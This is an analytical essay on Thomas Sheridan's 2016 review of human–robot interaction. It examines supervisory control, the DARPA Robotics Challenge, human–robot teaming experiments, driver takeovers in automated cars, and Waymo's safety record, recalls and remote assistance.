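# Thomas B. Sheridan's 2016 review of human–robot interaction

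## The article, its author and its four kinds of robot

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people instruct and supervise robots, ride in them, work beside them and talk to them. The field draws on engineering, computer science and psychology, and the robots it studies range from remote arms that handle nuclear waste to dolls that hold a conversation. Thomas B. Sheridan's *Human–Robot Interaction* (2016) is an eight-page survey of the field in the journal *Human Factors*. Sheridan sorts robots into four areas of use, identifies five research problems, and argues that people will control essentially all robots for the foreseeable future.

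Sheridan is professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of the study of supervisory control, and a former president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). In HFES's *Fellow Profile*, he recalls riding centrifuges and ejection seats as a young officer in an Air Force medical laboratory during the Korean War, which left him fascinated by how people and machines work together. MIT then let him put together a doctorate across departments, with psychology courses from Harvard. He finished it in 1959 and stayed at MIT, where his title was professor of engineering and applied psychology. MIT News' *Sheridan appointed to Ford Professorship* says the title reflects the mixture in his work.

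In *Relation to Other Fields*, a chapter of their survey of human–robot interaction, Goodrich and Schultz rank Sheridan's writings on remote robots and supervisory control as perhaps the most influential on those subjects. They emphasize a ten-step scale of automation that he devised with William Verplank, which runs from direct control by a person, through computer advice on decisions, to supervisory control. Sheridan therefore helped develop the central concept of his 2016 review, and readers can expect it to shape his view of the field.

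Sheridan wrote for human factors researchers, who study how people perform with machines and how to design machines to suit them. Goodrich and Schultz trace the field to engineering psychology, ergonomics and the analysis of accidents. In a short history of the discipline, Sheridan writes that after the Second World War many scientists in government laboratories returned to universities and companies and set up laboratories there. Design engineers got the results of their experiments from handbooks. By 2016 human factors researchers had a long record in aviation, but Sheridan thought they had written few of the papers on human–robot interaction outside aviation, and he wanted them to write more.

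*Human Factors* received the manuscript of *Human–Robot Interaction* in October 2015, accepted it in March 2016, and published it online on April 20, 2016. The print version appeared that June in volume 58, number 4, pages 525–532. Sheridan calls the article a mini-review, and he ran no experiment for it. It covers applications from surgery to policing in eight pages, so most get little more than a sentence or two.

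### Steering a machine and supervising one

Supervisory control is the survey's unifying idea. A person plans a task, instructs a computer to do it, monitors the result, intervenes when needed and learns from experience. The idea is modelled on the way a human supervisor works with subordinates. Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell proposed it in 1967 for machines in deep space, as Brooks and Sheridan recount in their 1979 MIT report *Superman* (short for "supervisory manipulation"). Signals to a distant spacecraft and the pictures it sends back both arrive late, so steering by eye is slow and error-prone. The delay matters much less when the operator sends a whole instruction and leaves the details to a computer on the spacecraft.

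The list of five functions is a convenience. In *Automation*, a short undated essay, Sheridan lists six because he separates diagnosing a problem from the intervention that follows.

The survey distinguishes teleoperators from telerobots. A teleoperator is a remote machine that follows a person's continuous control movements. A telerobot carries out parts of a task by itself, and a human supervisor reprograms it from time to time. Brooks and Sheridan explain that under direct control, the operator's signals go straight to the remote arm and its sensor readings come straight back. Under supervisory control, the operator sends a coded instruction. A computer at the remote end interprets it, acts on the sensor readings itself, and returns only what the operator needs to supervise. The same arm can therefore be a teleoperator or a telerobot, depending on how it is being controlled at the time.

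Thurston Brooks, then a master's student of Sheridan's, tried both methods in the laboratory, for example by having an operator use a mechanical arm to close a valve, as a stand-in for work on the sea floor. A curtain hid the arm, so the operator saw it only through one or two video views. Under hand control, the operator moved the arm's hand to the valve, lined it up with the handle, gripped and turned, correcting each movement from the picture.

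Under supervisory control, the operator still steered the hand to the valve, because the computer had no record of where the valve was. The operator then only had to start a stored program and watch as the computer closed the hand on the handle, turned it and measured the force. If the force stayed below a set limit, the computer opened the hand and repeated the cycle. Once the force passed the limit, the computer displayed a message, released the handle and returned control to the operator. The system also had separate modes for defining a program, editing it, and interrupting it to move the arm manually, which correspond fairly closely to the supervisor's teaching, learning and intervening.

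Whether supervisory control was faster than hand control depended on the controls and the view. Brooks compared four kinds of hand control. In two, the remote arm copied the movements of an arm the operator held, and in one of these the operator could also feel the forces on the remote arm. In the other two, the operator set the arm's speed with a joystick or switches. Closing the valve was faster under supervisory control than under all four when the operator had a single video view, but only faster than the more awkward ones when there were two views. Supervisory control also led to fewer collisions.

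These figures need some care because the comparison is calculated from one skilled man's hand-controlled runs and assumes that the program never failed. Only one subject did the valve task, and it must have been Brooks, since he was the experienced operator who performed every task in the study. Brooks and Sheridan added the program's running time, which they treated as constant, to the time he had needed to reach the valve by hand, instead of timing complete runs under the computer. They estimated the collisions in a similar way, by counting those that happened on the way to the valve.

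Of the other five tasks in the study, digging also had a single subject, and the other four had three each. Supervisory control did best at fetching a tool from a rack and putting it back, where the computer had the positions in advance. But sorting thirteen scattered blocks into two buckets was faster with a robot arm that copied the operator's arm movements, whether or not the operator could feel the forces. The sorting task also produced an error specific to supervisory control, in which a subject occasionally pressed the wrong button and the computer put the block in the wrong bucket.

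Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control could improve on every form of hand control except an arm that copied the operator's arm movements and gave the operator a sense of force. They made the comparison under the conditions most favourable to hand control, with no signal delay and good visibility. They reasonably expected supervisory control to have a greater advantage at the bottom of the sea or in space, but ran out of time to test this.

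### The four areas

Sheridan divides human–robot interaction by application. One area is routine work by robots under human supervision, such as assembly in factories. HFES's press release on the survey, *Robots may be able to lift, drive, and chat* (2016), gives the handling of packages in Amazon's warehouses as another example. People program these telerobots for a repetitive job and step in when the job changes or something jams.

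Another area is the remote control of machines in dangerous or inaccessible places. HFES mentions the wrecked nuclear plant at Fukushima, and the area also includes spacecraft and undersea vehicles. In 1966, for example, an American hydrogen bomb lay on a slope at the edge of an underwater canyon off Palomares in Spain, still attached to a drifting parachute. Brooks and Sheridan relate that the crewed submersible Alvin became entangled when it tried to mark the bomb, then kept its distance while a remotely operated vehicle, CURV I, made the attachments and raised the bomb. Machines in this area may be teleoperators or telerobots, depending on how much the operator hands over to the computer.

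The next kind is automated vehicles that carry people as passengers. Sheridan puts self-driving cars, trains and commercial aircraft in this group. He counts an airliner as a telerobot, although its pilots sit inside it. The definition requires a human supervisor who reprograms a machine that carries out pieces of a task by itself, and the supervisor can sit anywhere. For most of a flight, pilots fill this role by entering a route into the flight computer, watching the instruments while the autopilot flies, and entering new instructions when air traffic control or the weather requires a change.

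Goodrich and Schultz had taken much the same view, regarding an aircraft as a very capable robot that carries its operator and a modern car as a semi-autonomous robot that carries people. Classifying vehicles this way lets researchers apply decades of cockpit research to robots. But findings about airline pilots, who are selected, trained and tested, may not hold for the users of automated road vehicles. Goodrich and Schultz point out that these users include people with no training at all.

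The remaining area is social interaction, in which robots entertain, teach, comfort or assist. HFES's example is the Barbie doll that converses with children. Supervisory control fits this area least well, because there may be no task comparable to closing a valve, and the person interacting with the robot may be a child who has no idea of supervising anything.

The four areas are defined by different criteria and can overlap. Routine work and social interaction are kinds of use, while the remote machines and the passenger vehicles differ mainly in where the person is. A robot that lifts an elderly patient out of bed, one of the applications HFES takes from the survey, does a routine physical job, but its success also depends on whether the patient will accept being lifted by it. Sheridan's division shows where research was going on, which is probably enough for a short survey.

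Progress was uneven in 2016. Sheridan judged that specialised teleoperators had proved effective in hazardous environments and in medicine, and specialised telerobots in space and in repetitive industrial work. He considered four lines of research to be at an initial stage: self-driving cars, close collaboration between people and robots in handling objects, human control of humanoid robots in hazardous environments, and social interaction. He thought nobody had yet shown that a general-purpose humanoid robot was effective. The successful machines were built for one kind of job, with a trained person in charge. In most of the unproven cases, a robot must cope with open-ended surroundings or untrained people.

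Sheridan identifies five problems for human factors researchers that apply across the areas: analysing tasks that involve people and moving robots; teaching robots while avoiding unintended consequences; the mental models that people and robots have of each other; using robots in education; and the culture, fears and values of people who will live with robots.

### Sheridan's caveats and the survey's reception

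Sheridan warns that his specific conclusions may soon be invalid because the field is changing so quickly. He also says its researchers prefer building demonstrations to validating conclusions. This complaint applies to some of his own evidence, since he cites many research papers and live demonstrations of robots under various forms of human control as signs of the field's success. A demonstration shows that a robot can perform a task under conditions its builders chose, but not how often it fails or how it compares with another way of doing the job. The 1979 valve study, though small, did compare one form of control with another and count the collisions. Sheridan's judgements of what had "proven successful" are best read as an experienced engineer's assessment, better supported for undersea arms and factory robots, which had years of use, than for newer machines.

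HFES promoted the survey in a press release on April 26, 2016, which emphasised safety, trust and Sheridan's call for human factors researchers to take up the field's problems. In 2023, the society described the survey as one of the most cited publications in *Human Factors* when it announced *Research to Practice*, a webinar series on what research means for practitioners. At the webinar on August 16, Sheridan, then 93, revisited the paper with Justin Croyle, a safety engineer at Amazon's robotics division who specialises in mobile robots. According to HFES's speaker biography, Croyle's work there had led to certified safety systems in more than 520,000 robots.

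## The case for lasting human control, and the case for robots as partners

Sheridan's central claim is that "all robots for the foreseeable future will be controlled by humans". The claim covers both teleoperators and telerobots, though he says a telerobot is only "intermittently monitored and reprogrammed". Researchers who favour human–robot teaming also expect robots to keep needing people, but they think person and robot should adapt to each other as partners, and that the pair does worse when the robot is treated as a subordinate.

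### Why Sheridan expects people to stay in control

In the late 1940s Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from behind a protective wall. The operator moved handles on one side, and linkages made the arms on the other side copy the movement. The operator did all the seeing, deciding and correcting. Goertz later replaced the linkages with motors and electrical signals, so the operator could sit much farther away. Many surgical robots still work this way. A surgeon moves controls at a console, and instruments inside the patient follow on a smaller scale.

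Between Goertz's arms and the robots of 2016, machines became more precise and could work alone for longer, but people still planned the work, gave the instructions and stepped in when the machine got stuck. Sheridan expects this to continue, partly because artificial intelligence lacks context. A robot sent to fetch a box may not recognize that the box is propping a door open. He also argues that the first 90% of replacing a person is much easier than the last 10%. Routine cases come up often, so engineers can design for them. Each exception is rare, but there are many of them, and a solution to one may not help with the next.

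The 90% rule is an engineer's rule of thumb, and there is no scale for measuring what percentage of a person a robot has replaced. The argument from context has held up less well. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) review ways to control AI in *Human control of AI systems*. They describe foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets, handle text and images, and take instructions in ordinary language. A robot that runs on such a model has much of the general knowledge that the machines of 2016 lacked. But Tsamados and his co-authors also report that these models were poor at recognising and communicating tasks they could not do. A robot needs that ability to call for help with the last 10%.

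### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Sheridan's main evidence is a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in California in June 2015. DARPA started the programme after the Fukushima disaster to speed up work on robots that could enter places too dangerous for people. According to the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), the robots had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task with a plug or a switch, cross rubble and climb stairs, and they carried their own power.

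Sheridan makes two factual errors that don't affect his argument. He writes that 19 teams entered and that there were six tasks. There were eight tasks, and Pellerin (2015), in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, a US Defense Department report, counts 23 teams. Sheridan may have taken the number of teams that scored for the number that entered, since Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that 19 teams scored. The six tasks could come from a list like Pellerin's, which names only six of the eight.

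DARPA deliberately degraded the radio links between robots and operators. Krotkov and his co-authors explain that the agency wanted to encourage supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out an instruction without a person guiding each movement. The New York Times' *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015) reports that robots often stood motionless for minutes while they waited for the connection to improve. The degraded links made continuous teleoperation impractical for much of the course, but still possible in places. The German team NimbRo, which came fourth, relied on more direct control. The Robot Report counted nine people controlling the team's robot during different tasks, one of them in a virtual-reality headset.

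The winner was DRC-Hubo, a humanoid from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) that could kneel and roll on wheels. According to Scientific American, it finished all eight tasks in less than 45 minutes, and two American robots finished them in just over 50 and just over 55 minutes.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, whose team competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, give the best account of how people and robots shared the work there. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* combines their own observations with reports that other teams volunteered. In a typical task, the operator marked an object, such as a valve, in a camera image or laser scan. Software on many robots then worked out the object's exact position and size, and the robot carried out a plan its programmers had prepared for that task. Legged robots planned their own steps, which the operator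 could adjust, and the leading humanoids balanced on their own. No robot was entirely teleoperated or entirely autonomous. This is supervisory control much as Sheridan describes it.

The failures also fit his 90% rule. KAIST had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot fell coming off the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimetres. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Atkeson and his co-authors concluded that their own robot was one of only two, among the teams that attempted every task, that would have got through both days without people physically rescuing it.

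The contest is weaker evidence that robots *must* depend on people. DARPA set it up to encourage supervised autonomy, so teams had little reason to try anything else. When the third-placed robot, CHIMP, lost its radio link while driving, it crashed the car. Atkeson and his co-authors think CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself, or driven the whole course, which would make its dependence on people a design choice.

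### When the operator is the problem

People were also a major source of failure in the contest. The top six teams all made serious operator errors, which led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the weak point, but concluded that it was the operators, who were responsible for many of the failures as well as the good performances. They found no case of a robot falling because it moved too fast, but hurrying caused operators to make mistakes. Their evidence has the usual weaknesses of self-reporting, although teams had little to gain by exaggerating their own errors.

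One remedy was to use software as a check on the operator. The team's software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when it was about to push itself over. During the drilling task, this gave the remote operator time to move it back to a stable position. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' methods of interaction with their results and found that balancing the abilities of operator and robot was one of the features associated with better performance. This correlation comes from a small number of very different robots, so it cannot show that the balance caused the success.

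Remote operation was still difficult in 2022. Rea and Seo (2022) note in their review, *Still Not Solved*, that a single robot in an emergency may need several specialised operators, who still struggle to avoid basic collisions. An operator has to build a picture of a distant place from sensor readings while working out how to move the robot. Adding cameras can make this harder, because a person can attend to only so much at once. Giving the robot more of the work frees the operator for other jobs, but the operator then has to catch up on the situation when something goes wrong.

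Having too little to do is also a problem, because watching a machine that rarely fails is dull and attention wanders. Tsamados and his co-authors describe a cycle in which operators who are seldom involved lose their skills, miss important signals and trust the system too much. They then intervene badly when they have to, and organisations respond by automating more. Sheridan had written about these dangers himself, but he and the advocates of teaming disagree about the remedy.

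### Robots that adapt to their partners

Advocates of teaming want the machine to share in deciding who does what. Tsamados and his co-authors argue that a supervisor mostly corrects a system after something has gone wrong, whereas a team member influences its behaviour continuously. Teaming requires person and machine to have a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, ways to report problems, commitments that make their behaviour predictable, and habits built through repeated work. Tsamados and his co-authors draw their examples mainly from defence, and they review arguments rather than test teams against supervisors.

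The experimental evidence from robots includes a study that Sheridan cites, *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011). In it, 16 people each built three structures from toy blocks with the help of Nexi, a wheeled robot with two arms. Only the person could build, but either partner could fetch bags of blocks from the floor. The rules required the robot to fetch at least three of the six bags.

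Eight participants told Nexi which bag to bring each time. The other eight worked with Chaski, a program that chose the robot's next job. Chaski started from a plan that listed the activities, their order, who could do each one and how long each might take. Both partners announced when they started and finished an activity, and the program used these updates to pick jobs that would keep the person from waiting.

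Participants who worked with Chaski spent an average of 6 seconds idle, compared with 44 seconds for those who gave the orders. This is the 85% reduction reported in the paper's abstract, and it was statistically significant. But the whole job took 11 to 16 minutes on average, so the 38-second difference is a small part of it. The Chaski teams finished 7–12% sooner, but with so few people, that could easily have been due to chance.

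They also agreed more strongly that Nexi was trustworthy. But the groups differed significantly on only this one of 17 questionnaire statements, and with that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. Sheridan writes that the study tracked the worker's limbs and found a preference for the adaptive robot, but Shah and colleagues report neither. Their cameras tracked the robot, the bags and the table.

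His description is closer to a later experiment on robot motion in a shared workspace. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) compared a robot that took the shortest path to its target with one that planned its movements around the person. With the adaptive robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster, and person and robot spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3%, but the person's fell by only 2.96%. They also stayed 15.1% farther apart, and participants said they felt safer and more comfortable. The most interesting result is the gain in both speed and separation, because a robot that keeps its distance might be expected to slow the work down.

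Neither experiment contradicts Sheridan. Lasota and Shah's robot changed its path but kept the job its programmers had given it. In the block-building study, the researchers wrote the plan and estimated the durations from a pilot study, so they did the planning and teaching that Sheridan assigns to a supervisor. The person at the table, however, no longer had to give orders. One participant in the group that did have to give them complained that Nexi ought to know which blocks to bring without being told.

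The experiment did differ from supervision in another way. Participants had to finish any activity they had announced, because Chaski could not revise its plan if someone changed their mind. Supervisors do not normally have to make that kind of commitment when they direct a machine. The teaming view is right that cooperation can constrain both sides, even when people have set the goal.

A scheduling experiment by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues also gives a reason not to leave the division of work entirely to the person. People gave themselves a disproportionate share of the work more often when a robot was on the team than when all their teammates were human. The researchers noticed this pattern after the fact, so it needs a direct test.

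### Factories, warehouses and humanoids since 2016

Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that Rethink Robotics introduced in 2012, was meant to make supervision easy enough for any worker. A worker taught it a job by guiding its arms through the task. Its springy joints made it safe to stand beside but less precise than many factory jobs require. Sales were disappointing, and the company closed in October 2018. Because Baxter was a telerobot, its failure does not count against Sheridan's claim, but it shows that a robot can be easy to teach and still not be useful enough to buy.

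In Amazon's warehouses, each robot gets much less human supervision. Central software directs robots that carry shelves around a fenced floor, and workers go in to pick up fallen goods or free a stuck machine. The company deployed its millionth robot in 2025. People couldn't watch that many machines individually, so they mostly set up the system and deal with exceptions.

Direct human control of humanoids has lasted longer than promotional videos suggest. Remote staff helped control the Optimus robots that Tesla showed guests at an event in October 2024. A year later, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, and offered to have remote workers guide it through chores it could not yet do alone.

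Teleoperation is now also used to train robots. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Engineers then train a neural network to produce suitable movements from new images. Figure, another maker of humanoids, said in February 2025 that it had used about 500 hours of teleoperated work to train Helix, the software that controls its robots. One trained network can run on any number of machines, so an hour of human steering may now support far more robot work than it did in Goertz's laboratory.

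Whether a person should step in at all depends on the person. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel, by placing a point on the map for the robot to head for. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared how much ground the robot covered with and without the intervention.

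The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, usually when the robot stalled or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it longer to recover on its own. The experienced people also achieved better coverage than the robot did alone, while the novices' help made no significant difference to coverage. Yet the novices who rated their confidence put it at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2.

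In one tunnel, the robot did better without help. It was not stuck for most of the run, and its main mistake, taking a long tunnel it had already explored, came late. Few participants noticed, and most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask when it needed help.

Only five experts took part. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant intervened, so nobody could correct a bad decision. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Even so, the comparison with the unaided robot is valuable, because studies of supervision often leave it out and it shows that human control can persist without improving the result.

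### What would prove Sheridan wrong

Sheridan's claim is hard to refute because "intermittently" has no lower limit and "the foreseeable future" has no end date. The Japanese company FANUC has run robots unattended in an unlit factory for weeks at a time. They still count as telerobots because people program them and reprogram them when the product changes. A driverless car whose maker updates its software also counts, as would a robot that somebody checked once a year. The definition does not require the supervisor to understand the machine or to be able to stop it in time.

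On this reading, the claim is almost certainly true, but it means little more than that people own robots and decide what they are for. Teaming does not contradict it. One definition of teaming that Tsamados and colleagues quote requires that the human can intervene in the machine's work and revise its goals, and a human partner with those powers is still a supervisor in Sheridan's sense.

Even the broad version of the claim would be false if a robot chose its own goals and changed its own program over a long working life with no person checking on it, or if a fleet of robots maintained and reassigned one another without human instructions. The case is harder when a person approves whatever the machine proposes and could not realistically do otherwise. That would probably count as control under Sheridan's wording, although most people would not call it control.

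A narrower, more useful claim is that robots doing open-ended work will continue to need a person who can step in during the work, and will do worse without one. Researchers could test this by recording how often people intervene per hour of robot work, and by running the same robots without a supervisor. If interventions became very rare and removing the supervisor made no difference, the claim would be false for that kind of work. It was already false in fenced factories when Sheridan wrote, and clearly true for the robots at the DARPA finals. In the simulated tunnels, whether it held depended on the tunnel and the supervisor.

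## Whether a person can take over from an automated vehicle

Sheridan makes two claims about self-driving cars that can now be checked against ten years of evidence. He writes that it is "fallacious to assume" that a driver will stay alert while the automation works and take over within seconds when it fails. He also argues that traffic depends on eye contact and hand signals between people, which AI handles badly. Together, these claims imply a problem for carmakers, because the car still needs a human backup and the driver is poorly suited to that role.

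The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicle automation into levels, which differ in how much they require of the driver. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car lets the driver do something else, such as watch a video, until it signals the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver but works only within set areas and conditions.

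### How long drivers take

At 65 mph, a car covers just over 95 feet a second. A driver who takes three seconds to respond travels 286 feet in that time, nearly the length of an American football field, and then needs roughly another 200 feet of hard braking to stop on a dry road.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Takeover time starts when the car asks the driver to take over and usually ends when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way, so it measures only the start of the response. The distribution also has a long tail of slow drivers, who won't have enough time if a carmaker designs for the average.

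Takeover times can be shorter in real cars than in simulators. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but the people in a manufacturer's test car are usually employees whose job is to watch the road. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better when the warning gives drivers somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when it comes much too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm.

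A Level 2 car may give no warning, since spotting the problem is the driver's job. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, excluding planned turns and stops at lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. Many drivers were therefore paying attention and stepped in without a prompt, which counts against the strongest reading of Sheridan's claim.

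The danger often grew after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is how long the gap would last if both vehicles kept their speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Even a successful takeover doesn't end the danger at once, partly because a car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect.

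The data come from cars running openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install themselves, sometimes only to record what the factory system does. These drivers may watch their cars more closely than most. The dataset also contains only takeovers, so it leaves out cases where a driver should have taken over and didn't.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The crashes killed three people, and Collision Repair Mag reports that neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered in the moments before impact. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's display just before hitting a stopped Honda at 74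 mph, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes and called for better systems to detect distraction.

The other crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence for Sheridan's argument. The NTSB attributed it to the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, and a drunk driver might have crashed in any car. Moments earlier, another driver had swerved around the same stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the roadside barriers, so the scene was difficult even for a driver who saw the vehicles and reacted.

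A larger American inquiry concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the driver must also watch at all times. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, stepped up an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The investigation began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The article is mainly about a crash in which the driver had taken control. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed.

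### Google's decision to remove the driver

Google had stopped trusting drivers as a backup before Sheridan's review appeared. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a test in autumn 2012 in which Google employees from outside the project used automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were filming them. But while his car was travelling at 65 mph, one employee turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

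Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided instead to build cars that needed no human intervention. It cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel about 1,600 feet at 65 mph. Google published this account three years after the test, to explain a strategy it was already pursuing, and did not report how many volunteers stopped paying attention. But people who know they are on camera should behave more carefully than usual, so ordinary drivers would probably do worse.

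There is a good argument for the decision to remove the driver. People supervising a machine that rarely fails lose attention and skill, so each improvement to the vehicle can make the driver a worse backup. Without a driver, engineers have to solve the difficult cases, but passengers no longer depend on someone being alert at an unpredictable moment.

Google's project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about three instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

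Waymo produced this comparison itself. It counts all its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports operators must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. Crashes are more common in some parts of a city than others, so Waymo gives more weight to the human figures from areas where its cars drive most. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

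The comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But police records miss some human crashes, and Waymo doesn't correct for this in the serious-injury figure, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from old miles may be weak evidence about today's cars.

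These choices are unlikely to account for a gap as large as 95%. On the streets where Waymo operates, removing the driver has probably made travel much safer than ordinary driving. The figures don't establish whether it is safer than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver, because they compare Waymo with everyone on the road. Removing the driver also doesn't help people who own partly automated cars. Newsday noted in March 2026 that no fully autonomous vehicle was on sale to the American public.

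### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo had suspended freeway trips in May after similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July, but its corrections did not solve the problem. After the California ban, it suspended them nationwide again.

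Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo listed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. As a temporary remedy, it kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November.

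The recall over hand signals and the encounter with the Highway Patrol both support Sheridan directly. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that officers create a break in traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car the first time it happened. A person can work out what the officer wants without knowing the rule. The construction closures fit less well, because equipment and signs mark a closed lane, and nobody has to catch the driver's eye. They look more like the rare exceptions in Sheridan's rule about the last 10%.

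Waymo's crash record also limits the claim, because it suggests that driving safely in a city doesn't require eye contact. Waymo reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, even though people often negotiate who goes first at crossings and junctions. A car that sees in every direction and brakes early can avoid hitting people without exchanging glances with them. But injury counts barely measure a different task, which is obeying someone who overrides the normal rules. Sheridan was right that AI would find some human signals difficult, but so far this has shown up more in disobedience and obstruction than in collisions. Freeways are still an open question, since Waymo's comparison excludes them and the list of 11 incidents doesn't include the number of miles driven.

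### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars have no driver on board, but they can send questions to remote agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars, though some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. Nobody can watch traffic for that many cars, and Waymo says the agents answer requests from a queue instead.

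The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car going 25 mph travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but it matters less to someone answering a question, because reading and replying take seconds anyway. The car has to remain safe without help during that time.

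In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the driverless-truck company's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Tesla replied that its operators can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo replied that it had never used remote driving. It had built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used the tool only in training.

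None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars receive help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests reveals little, because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That objection is fair, but Waymo could address it by publishing how many requests agents answered and how often an answer changed what the car did.

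A wrong answer from a remote assistant can lead an automated car to drive on when it should stay stopped, as happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody crashed.

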